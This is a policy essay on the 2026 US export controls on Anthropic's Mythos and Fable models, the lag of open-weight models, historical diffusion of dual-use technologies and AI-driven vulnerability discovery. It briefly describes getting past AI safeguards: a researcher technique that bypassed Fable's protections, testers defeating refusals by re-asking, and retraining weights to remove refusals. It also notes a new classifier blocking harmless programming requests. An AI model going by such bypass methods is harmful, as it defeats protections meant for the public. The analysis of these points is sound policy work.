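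On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for that model. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

The withdrawal came with conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen:

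- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company will give officials earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to test them. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

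*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard the order was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic offers some support for this, reporting that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass that led to the order added almost no risk.

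Anthropic had an interest in that result, though others could repeat the test. More importantly, the government may have been worried about the next bypass. Anthropic says Mythos is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a method that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public an ability it could not get elsewhere. Nobody had found such a method by June 30, but Anthropic expects that some bypasses will always be possible. The reversal was also not simply a defeat for the government, which got something in return for lifting the order.

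### Did the order repeat the encryption controls?

In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) says the order rested on the same doctrine as the encryption rules. In the 1990s, showing encryption code to a foreigner could count as exporting it, even inside an American laboratory. Under the same doctrine in 2026, Anthropic's foreign engineers could not use models they may have helped to build.

However, the order stretched the idea of an export further. The encryption rules covered the transfer of a program, which the recipient could then keep. Fable's users never received the model; they sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review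 blog found nothing in the statute or the regulations establishing that access is an export. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that officials had applied rules designed for separate transfers to a service that is always available.

The free speech argument is also harder to make for AI than it was for encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit in the 1990s, argues that restricting AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. But Bernstein wanted to publish a program he had written, while Anthropic was keeping its weights secret. The order therefore restricted the use of a service, and any free speech claim has to rest mainly on people's need for AI tools to express themselves.

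The two policies are most alike in that both hurt Americans as well as the foreigners they targeted. The 1990s rules left most Americans with browsers that had weak encryption. In 2026, Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Moussouris argued that the order harmed defenders and did nothing to stop attackers. She is probably right about the defenders, because the trusted partners lost Mythos for two weeks and had no equal substitute. Attackers lost only the guarded version, and other models could do what the Amazon researchers had made it do.

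The policies differ most in whether the government could enforce them. Anthropic shut off Fable around the world almost immediately. Nobody could have shut off PGP, because it was already on thousands of private computers. Critics can fairly call the order clumsy, badly grounded in law or unnecessary, but the history of encryption gives little reason to doubt that the government can restrict a model running on one company's machines.

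Such orders may still drive customers elsewhere. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised that no border could limit access to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, but it could choose when to release it and how to advertise it. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI.

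### How far behind open-weight models are

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most careful public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, though only for hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

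The institute gave each model 70 short tasks and up to five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer tests, where a model had to attack a simulated company network step by step, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had fewer of these tests and considers them weaker evidence.

Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

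The gap may have grown since. The best closed models improved sharply in April 2026, and AISI warned that its estimate could not show how soon open models would match that improvement. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was the best open-weight model they had tested but still far behind the leading American models at attacking software, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

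The largest American companies also have unreleased models, and danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, thinks open models are probably falling further behind those. How long defenders have to prepare therefore depends on which closed model the open ones need to match. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag behind the public models of early 2026, but not necessarily behind later ones.

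### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are a file. At one byte per parameter, the file for a trillion-parameter model is one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can take down its own copy but can't delete theirs. The same thing happened with the disk encryption program TrueCrypt. Its anonymous developers abandoned it in 2014, and groups in at least three countries continued with their own versions.

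A developer that publishes a model also gives up control over its safeguards. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report by putting a new classifier between Fable and all of its users, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifier out. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by asking again a few times.

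Hardware partly limits who can use open models. Some are small enough to run on a phone or laptop, but the most capable ones need specialized chips. Cloud companies that rent out those chips can watch for abuse, and a government could order them to refuse to run certain models. That would stop some careless users, much as the 40-bit limit did, but not a government or a well-funded gang with its own machines.

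### The dispute over controlling open weights

The case for control is that publishing a dangerous model is a lasting mistake, whereas a mistake with a hosted model can be corrected in days. The best time to act is therefore before publication, when only a few developers have the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

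Even a short delay could be useful. Suppose defenders need nine months to repair the flaws that a new closed model can find, and an equally capable open model appears after five months. Attackers would have four months to exploit whatever remains unrepaired. If the open model's developers waited another three months to release it, attackers would have only one month.

Opponents argue that the delay would hold back the benefits of open models. Hospitals and companies can run an open model on their own machines without sending anyone their data, and its developer can't change or withdraw it. Researchers can study its internal workings, as AISI does in some of its safety work. A licensing system would probably also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends including speech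 protections either way.

danielms makes a different objection, that the greatest danger is an AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. Open models are not capable enough for that, he argues, and the people who download them lack the necessary computing power, so governments should concentrate on stopping the leading laboratories. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open models. His argument may be right about that danger, but it doesn't address criminals who could do serious harm with a much weaker model.

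The biggest practical obstacle is that most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing would not cover them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make developing safer open models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. Safer American models could help the many people who use a model without modifying it, but they would do little to stop attackers, who can choose the least restricted model available.

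A control would therefore need China's cooperation to have much effect. In the example above, if American developers waited the extra three months and Chinese developers did not, attackers would still have their four months. Chinese cooperation is possible. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Beijing already has a way to enforce a decision, because companies must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the Chinese public. More than 700 models had been through this process by the end of 2025.

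## Other technologies that spread

Strong encryption did less harm than officials had feared, but it may have been a lucky case. Dynamite, the AK-47 rifle, hacking tools, nuclear reactors and satellite navigation also spread from a few holders to many, with very different results.

### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It combined nitroglycerin, a powerful but unstable liquid, with an absorbent powder that made it safe enough to ship and sell. Miners and railway builders wanted it for blasting rock, and revolutionaries wanted it because one person could carry a bomb under a coat.

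In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) distinguishes closed innovation, which governments fund and keep to themselves, from open innovation, in which anyone can buy a new technology and find new uses for it. Nuclear weapons and radar came from closed innovation, while dynamite was an open technology that sold in Oregon for 36 cents a pound. Cronin argues there, and at greater length in her book *Power to the People*, that dynamite started the first global wave of modern terrorism.

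*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings in her data took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits her argument but is weak evidence for it. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, which is larger than England. Companies also built explosives factories near mines, railways and industrial cities, where there would have been angry workers and many targets even without a factory nearby.

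The historian Richard Bach Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, found no anarchist conspiracy to kill every ruler and destroy Western civilization, though contemporaries feared one. He counts at least 160 people killed by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, or about five a year, including victims of guns and daggers as well as dynamite. Assassins killed the most famous victims without dynamite, using a knife on President Sadi Carnot of France, a sharpened file on Empress Elisabeth of Austria, and revolvers on King Umberto of Italy and President William McKinley.

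The violence was far worse in Russia, where political killers murdered about 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907. Jensen cites one estimate that anarchists were responsible for at least half of these deaths. But Russian revolutionaries had been using dynamite since about 1880, some 25 years before anarchist terrorism began there during the revolution of 1905, when the government temporarily lost control of much of the country.

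Bombers also had alternatives to dynamite. The Orsini bomb, a hand-thrown device used in an 1858 attempt to kill Napoleon III, was less destructive, but attackers kept using versions of it for decades. Dynamite probably made bombings more common and deadlier, but it is unclear by how much.

In the 1880s, several European countries passed laws against the criminal use of explosives, starting with Britain in 1883. Hammes credits regulation with reducing bombings in Europe and contrasts this with the United States, where anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. One of the worst American bombings, on Wall Street in 1920, killed more than 30 people.

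The effect of these laws is hard to separate from other differences between countries. Jensen attributes Britain's relative safety in the 1890s to stable institutions, a very large labor movement and good police work. He also thinks harsh repression made anarchist violence worse. Governments could regulate the factories that made dynamite, but they hesitated because mining and construction depended on it.

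### The AK-47

The Soviet army adopted the AK-47 in the late 1940s and kept it secret for several years. From the second half of the 1950s, the Soviet government exported the rifle and helped allies manufacture it, and Yugoslavia copied it without permission. Governments therefore did much of the spreading, and some of them later faced rebels armed with the same rifle.

Cronin argues that this cheap, reliable weapon helped rebels defeat governments. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of her book, one reviewer reports her main figures: rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. Hammes suggests that the rifle could have contributed because rebels usually choose when and where to attack, so they gain more than government troops do when both sides have good close-range weapons.

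The comparison is too crude to measure the rifle's effect. It divides the century at 1950, when almost nobody outside the Soviet army had an AK-47. Many of the later wars were against colonial empires, which could withdraw. The superpowers also supplied rebels with money and other weapons. Cronin cautions that the rifle was not the only reason for the change.

In her reply to the reviewers, Cronin cites an estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people every year. This can only be a rough guess, because nobody records which model of rifle killed each victim of a civil war. If it were correct, these rifles would kill about ten million people in forty years without any single attack that the world would recognize as a catastrophe, so anyone looking only for one terrible event would miss the harm.

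We would still need to know how many of the people killed with AK-47s would have died without the rifle. Fighters could have used other rifles, and in Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. The AK-47 probably caused far fewer additional deaths than the number of people shot with it, but still a large number.

Wide ownership of rifles also did not protect people the way encryption did. Encrypting one person's messages does not make anyone else's easier to read. A village that buys rifles may deter some raiders, but its neighbors may feel less safe and buy rifles too.

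### Hacking tools stolen from the NSA

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced online that it had hacking tools taken from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. An intruder could use it to run programs on another machine over a network, without a password and without tricking anyone into clicking a link. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for more than five years before Microsoft learned of the flaw.

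| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft releases a patch, reportedly after a warning from the NSA |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12 | WannaCry begins to spread, 59 days after the patch |
| June 27 | NotPetya begins to spread, 105 days after the patch |

WannaCry, ransomware that copied itself from one computer to the next, infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other care trusts, which canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins limited the damage by accident. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered the address that same day to study the attack, which made new copies of the program shut themselves down.

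The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. Nearly all the infected computers ran Windows 7, and the patch for it had been available for two months. Hospitals often delay patches because an update can interfere with medical equipment, and many organizations do not know exactly which machines they have.

The attackers had already tried WannaCry without EternalBlue, which gives some idea of what the leak added. Those earlier versions spread using stolen passwords and reached only a handful of organizations in February and March. Within four weeks of being published, the leaked tool had helped turn minor malware into a worldwide emergency.

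NotPetya did more damage. Russian military hackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes, and sent the malware to its customers. The malware permanently scrambled their data and displayed a false ransom note. It also spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

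The patch gave less protection this time because NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. A department that had patched all its computers could therefore lose its files because another department had left one unpatched.

Advocates of openness can fairly blame the secrecy that came before the leak. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have fixed it years earlier, and most of the vulnerable machines would probably have had the patch by 2017. The agency also failed to keep its exploit secure, which supports the advocates' doubts about trusting institutions to hold dangerous tools. The case gives much less support to publishing such tools, because two months' warning was not enough for defenders even though the patch was free.

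### Civil nuclear assistance

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and others then helped dozens of countries with reactors, fuel and training. The danger was obvious from the start, because the same knowledge and some of the same equipment can produce material for a bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine countries have them today.

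India showed that civilian nuclear assistance could help a country build a nuclear explosive. In the 1950s Canada supplied it with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. No international inspectors monitored the reactor. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from its used fuel, and on May 18, 1974 they exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, which the government called a peaceful explosion.

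In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether India was part of a pattern, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, his later book *Atomic Assistance* argues that suppliers offer this help to win allies or secure oil supplies, and inadvertently spread nuclear weapons.

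Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked instead at countries building or operating reactors to generate electricity. He found 28 that never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009, including Japan, Finland and both German states. Five countries had begun an energy program before they sought weapons, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running when it did.

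Miller also found that between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction started weapons programs at a rate of 0.51 percent a year, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. The difference is based on only about four new weapons programs in one group and eleven in the other. Rich, industrialized countries are also more likely to build both reactors and bombs. Once Miller accounted for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons program were about 40 percent higher for countries with an energy program, which he could not distinguish from no effect. In seven of his nine statistical models, energy programs were associated with slightly fewer attempts to get the bomb.

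He attributes this to two political effects that offset the technical help. One is that an energy program attracts attention. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit its reactors to account for nuclear material, and foreign spies can watch its purchases and its scientists. American intelligence underestimated weapons programs in 15 percent of its assessments of countries with energy programs and 52 percent of those of countries without them. It also overestimated weapons programs more often in countries with energy programs. Iraq, Israel and North Korea each made secret progress toward a bomb without a nuclear power industry as cover.

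The other effect is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure over their nuclear work, most thought Taiwan had to give in because nuclear plants would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both gave up their weapons programs in the late 1970s, though they also feared losing American military protection.

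Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counts cooperation agreements and Miller counts power programs. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, so his test doesn't directly measure the risk from the kind that produced India's plutonium. Small-scale help may bring useful knowledge without much scrutiny or dependence, while a full power industry brings all three.

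Miller's evidence is also too thin to rule out a modest danger. If having an energy program raised a country's chance of starting a weapons program by 40 percent, from 0.2 to 0.28 percent a year, thirty countries with energy programs would start about one additional weapons program every forty years. No statistical test based on fifteen events could reliably detect an effect that small, but one more nuclear state could matter a great deal.

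Governments had to add the safeguards deliberately. After India's test, suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1978 the United States began requiring customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. Inspections can still miss facilities that a government hides, and governments can waive penalties when other interests seem more pressing. The United States waived sanctions against both India and Pakistan for this reason, and both now have nuclear weapons.

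### Satellite navigation

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) to guide its own forces. A GPS receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites and uses those times to calculate its position. The Pentagon feared that enemies would use the signals to aim weapons, so it added errors to the satellites' clocks and reported positions. Military receivers could remove the errors, but civilian ones were accurate only to about 100 meters, which was enough to find a harbor but not to hit a particular building.

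Engineers soon found a way around this policy, known as Selective Availability. A receiver at a precisely known position can measure the current error by comparing that position with its GPS reading. Its operator can then broadcast a correction to every receiver nearby. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a national system of such corrections, which would undo the error that another part of the government was adding.

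By the time President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals at midnight on May 1, 2000, the military had learned to jam those signals in a war zone without disrupting them elsewhere. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) argues that the old policy was not a failure, because it gave the Pentagon time to develop this more precise alternative.

The civilian gains were large. The Commerce Department estimates that GPS has brought the United States $1.4 trillion in economic benefits, but that total includes uses such as precise timing for telephone networks, some of which did not depend on removing the deliberate errors. A 1994 forecast comes closer to isolating the value of removing them. It predicted that sales of receivers and systems over ten years would be $64 billion without the errors and $42 billion with them.

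The Pentagon's fear looked exaggerated for more than a decade after 2000, until drones became cheap. Many drones use satellite navigation to hold their position in the wind or follow a programmed route. Law and colleagues mention that students at the University of Virginia built one from 3D-printed parts and an Android phone for less than $2,500. According to Hammes, the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours in 2017 and almost halted the Iraqi army's movements. By 2025 Russia was sending hundreds of long-range drones at Ukrainian cities in a single night. Many used satellite navigation and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, far less than most cruise missiles.

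Only a little of this harm can be blamed on the 2000 decision. Russia, China and the European Union now have their own satellite navigation systems, and the correction methods were in use before the policy ended. Many small attack drones don't need satellites, because a pilot steers them by video.

Jamming has been only partly effective against drones. Both armies in Ukraine jam satellite signals along the front, and drone makers have responded with better antennas, cameras that recognize the ground and fiber-optic cables that trail behind the drone. The interference also affects civilian airliners.

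A satellite signal differs from a rifle or a computer program because someone has to keep providing it. After the United States removed the deliberate errors from its civilian GPS signal in May 2000, it could have restored them at any time. It kept that option until 2007, when it decided to build its next satellites without the feature. It could therefore release the accurate signal without being certain that the decision was right.

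### Which cases people remember

People who favor open technology tend to cite encryption and GPS, while people who fear it cite dynamite, but none of these is a typical invention. Deborah Avant, a reviewer in the roundtable, asked Cronin why she had chosen dynamite and the AK-47 rather than other weapons. Cronin replied that she wanted to explain why these two had such an outsized effect on political violence, and had not tried to take a random sample.

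That is a reasonable way to study how weapons spread, and Cronin also discusses explosives that terrorists did not widely adopt, such as guncotton and gelignite. But we can't use it to estimate how often a new technology leads to a wave of violence. Avant also pointed out that the features Cronin considers dangerous, such as low price and ease of use, also make a technology useful. Thousands of cheap, simple products have spread, and no one has written a history of the harm they did.

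The history also leaves out secrets that never leaked. We know about EternalBlue because the NSA lost it. The public record overstates how careless intelligence agencies are if they have kept many similar tools safe, and understates it if thieves have stolen and used some of those tools without being noticed.

Warnings can also lead people to prevent the outcome they predict. Miller calls the belief that nuclear energy would spread nuclear weapons a partly "self-defeating prophecy", because the people who held it created inspections and export rules. Someone who saw only that Kennedy's forecast was wrong might conclude that these precautions had been unnecessary. It is easier to judge whether the precautions were needed for encryption, because governments removed most of them and we could see what followed.

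The verdict on GPS, like the verdict on Freeh's 1995 forecast, depends on when it is made. A historian writing in 2010 would have had little reason to mention drones.

Finally, survivors can't observe the worst outcomes. If a hundred planets each invented a technology with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, about ten would survive, and their historians would later write that the technology had spread safely. Those histories would be accurate, but anyone who judged the danger from them alone would put it far below 90 percent. Bostrom and two colleagues named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for it, because people who find themselves alive also have some reason to think they live on one of the safer planets.

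This problem mainly applies to disasters that leave almost nobody alive to study them. If a technology had killed 15 percent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the survivors would know. Encryption has caused no such disaster, which is therefore real evidence about its risk.

### Why conditions are more useful than averages

Suppose we judged that two of five past technologies had done more harm than good. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share among all similar technologies could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 85 percent. They are not a random sample, so the uncertainty is even greater. Averaging the cases would also mean treating a rifle and a satellite signal as equally informative about the next invention, whatever it is.

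A single well-documented case can still disprove a general rule, even if such cases are rare. NotPetya disproves the claim that a free remedy is enough to protect people. Taiwan's decision is strong evidence against the claim that a supplier loses all influence once it has shared a dangerous technology.

Comparisons can also suggest why outcomes differed. Suppliers kept some control over nuclear energy and GPS because users needed a continuing supply of fuel or signals, but nobody had similar control over a rifle or a published exploit. Dynamite became far deadlier in Russia when the state began to collapse, so the same technology can be much more dangerous in one time and place than in another. Before applying these comparisons to a new technology, we have to check whether the same conditions hold.

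## AI in computer security

Computer security is the field where AI most resembles encryption. Nearly every organization needs protection, defenders outnumber attackers, and a software update can carry a better defense to millions of machines. But unlike an encryption program, an AI model that finds vulnerabilities helps attackers break into other people's computers.

### One discovery, two uses

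Many vulnerabilities are small mistakes in code. A program might set aside room for 100 characters and then accept 200, so that the extra ones overwrite another part of its memory. A programmer who learns of this can write a patch that checks the length. An attacker can write an exploit, choosing the extra characters so that the computer treats them as instructions. Both need to know where the mistake is and what triggers it.

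The two tasks overlap even more in practice, because the surest way to prove that a flaw is real is to exploit it. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the weakness in HAWK, reads a program, guesses where it might fail, tests each guess and writes a report with a working exploit, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). This ability came from general improvements in reasoning about code and working independently, not from specific training, so Anthropic probably could not remove it without making the model worse at programming.

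Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested the model on a simulated attack on a company network, which took 32 steps from first contact to full control. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

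Earlier systems had already found real flaws. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a two-year contest for programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws the organizers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. That summer Google announced that its AI agent had uncovered a vulnerability known only to attackers in time for programmers to fix it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

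### From discovery to attack

AI has shortened the time it takes to find vulnerabilities more than it has shortened other steps. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 organizations using Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That number comes from a survey of some of the organizations, and outsiders can't check it because most of the flaws are still secret.

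The next stage is to report the flaw to someone who can fix it. This is slow for open-source software, which anyone can read and use but which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found there. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded some of the figures for May:

| Open-source vulnerabilities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
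|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. People must reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

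Maintainers also receive many reports they consider worthless. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical audit by a company that tracks exploited flaws, cites the case of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Anthropic says outside experts confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic sends many reports without that review, and its 94 percent includes real mistakes that maintainers see no reason to fix.

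However, the audit's best-known figure, 217 repaired vulnerabilities, understates the number of repairs. The figure, which Poireault (2026) repeated in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The company's fuller count on the same date was 629, which is still small compared with 5,087.

Companies can patch their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their programs. AI can draft patches too, but someone still has to check that a change fixes the problem without breaking anything. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported that a person would have to approve every patch produced by Anthropic's new scanning service. In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to speed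 up patching.

A patch protects only the machines that install it. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had released the patch, and AI does little to speed up installation when equipment is old or hard to take out of service. *Sovereign by necessity?* points to research on organizations that have little money and run old systems. These organizations can make little use of AI defenses, even though their attackers have AI.

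Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes by comparing the program before and after the update and working back from what changed. This once took days or weeks and now takes hours, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026).

Attackers often do not need to wait for a patch. *M-Trends 2026* reports that the average time from patch to attack fell to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026). This average covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. AI was probably not the main cause of either change. Kutscher's company, Mandiant, traced the vast majority of the break-ins it investigated to ordinary human and organizational failures.

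### How faster discovery can help attackers

Attackers can exploit a flaw before the software's maker knows about it (a zero-day attack), or they can wait for the patch and attack machines that have not installed it. Defenders who find flaws sooner can prevent zero-day attacks, but every patch they publish makes it easier to attack unpatched machines.

Suppose 1,000 hospital computers run the same program. Their owners install each patch at an even pace over 60 days, and attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit. When the exploit is ready, 500 computers are still open to attack, and that number falls to zero over the next 30 days. Each patch therefore leaves 7,500 machine-days of exposure (500 × 30 ÷ 2). The table shows what happens if AI triples the number of flaws found and lets attackers build an exploit on the day the patch appears.

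| | Patches a year | Days to build an exploit | Days until every machine has the patch | Machine-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 30 | 60 | 75,000 |
| AI finds more flaws | 30 | 30 | 60 | 225,000 |
| AI also builds exploits | 30 | 0 | 60 | 900,000 |
| Owners also install faster | 30 | 0 | 5 | 75,000 |

Exposure rises twelvefold, and the hospitals would have to install patches twelve times faster just to get back to where they started.

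The table doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had looked for the extra 20 flaws, which account for 600,000 of the 900,000 machine-days. If an attacker had found one of them first and used it secretly for a year, all 1,000 computers would have been open for that year, a total of 365,000 machine-days. Searching for the flaws therefore reduces exposure if attackers would otherwise have found at least two of the 20 and used them this way. That may well be realistic, since Mosk found that in the products of the large companies that later got Mythos, attackers were already using 57 percent of the exploited vulnerabilities when the public learned of them.

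Only about one percent of disclosed vulnerabilities are exploited within three months, and criminals have limited time to exploit them. AI could raise that share if it makes each flaw quick and easy to exploit.

Repair teams can also fall behind. If a team can fix 20 flaws a week and receives 25, its backlog grows by 260 in a year, however good the reports are. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's connected systems this way and concludes that faster discovery alone is not enough and that the company must also repair flaws faster, start with the flaws attackers are most likely to use, and reduce the connections that let an intruder move between systems.

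### Who received Mythos first

Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a head start. Attackers and defenders both improve if a developer releases a model to everyone, and neither does if the developer withholds it. *The Oracle's Gambit* argues that releasing the model to defenders first gives them a temporary lead over attackers, which replaces some of the time that secrecy about a new flaw used to give them.

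Anthropic first shared the model with eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries and said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting the patches installed.

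Most of the world's companies did not have access to Mythos, nor did the independent researchers who earn rewards by reporting flaws to software makers. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia, such as Huawei and Kaspersky. A company without the model could still install the partners' patches but could not use Mythos to check its own code.

This exclusion let Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, measure the effect of access. He compared 13 companies and organizations that had the model with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it, over the six months before and the six months after the launch. Before the launch, the 13 each disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities a month. Afterward, their disclosures rose by about 36 a month each relative to the Chinese firms, more than doubling, and the increase was largest for the flaws that could do the most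 damage. Published finds by their own security teams rose from about four a month to 32.

The project looks much smaller in VulnCheck's audit, where the company could attribute only 442 published vulnerabilities in seven months to Anthropic. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 organizations, and most of those disclosures would not be credited to Anthropic.

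The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. When Mosk used 26 large firms outside China instead, the increase was only about 40 percent and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison had to stop in May because some of those firms may have received access themselves after that.

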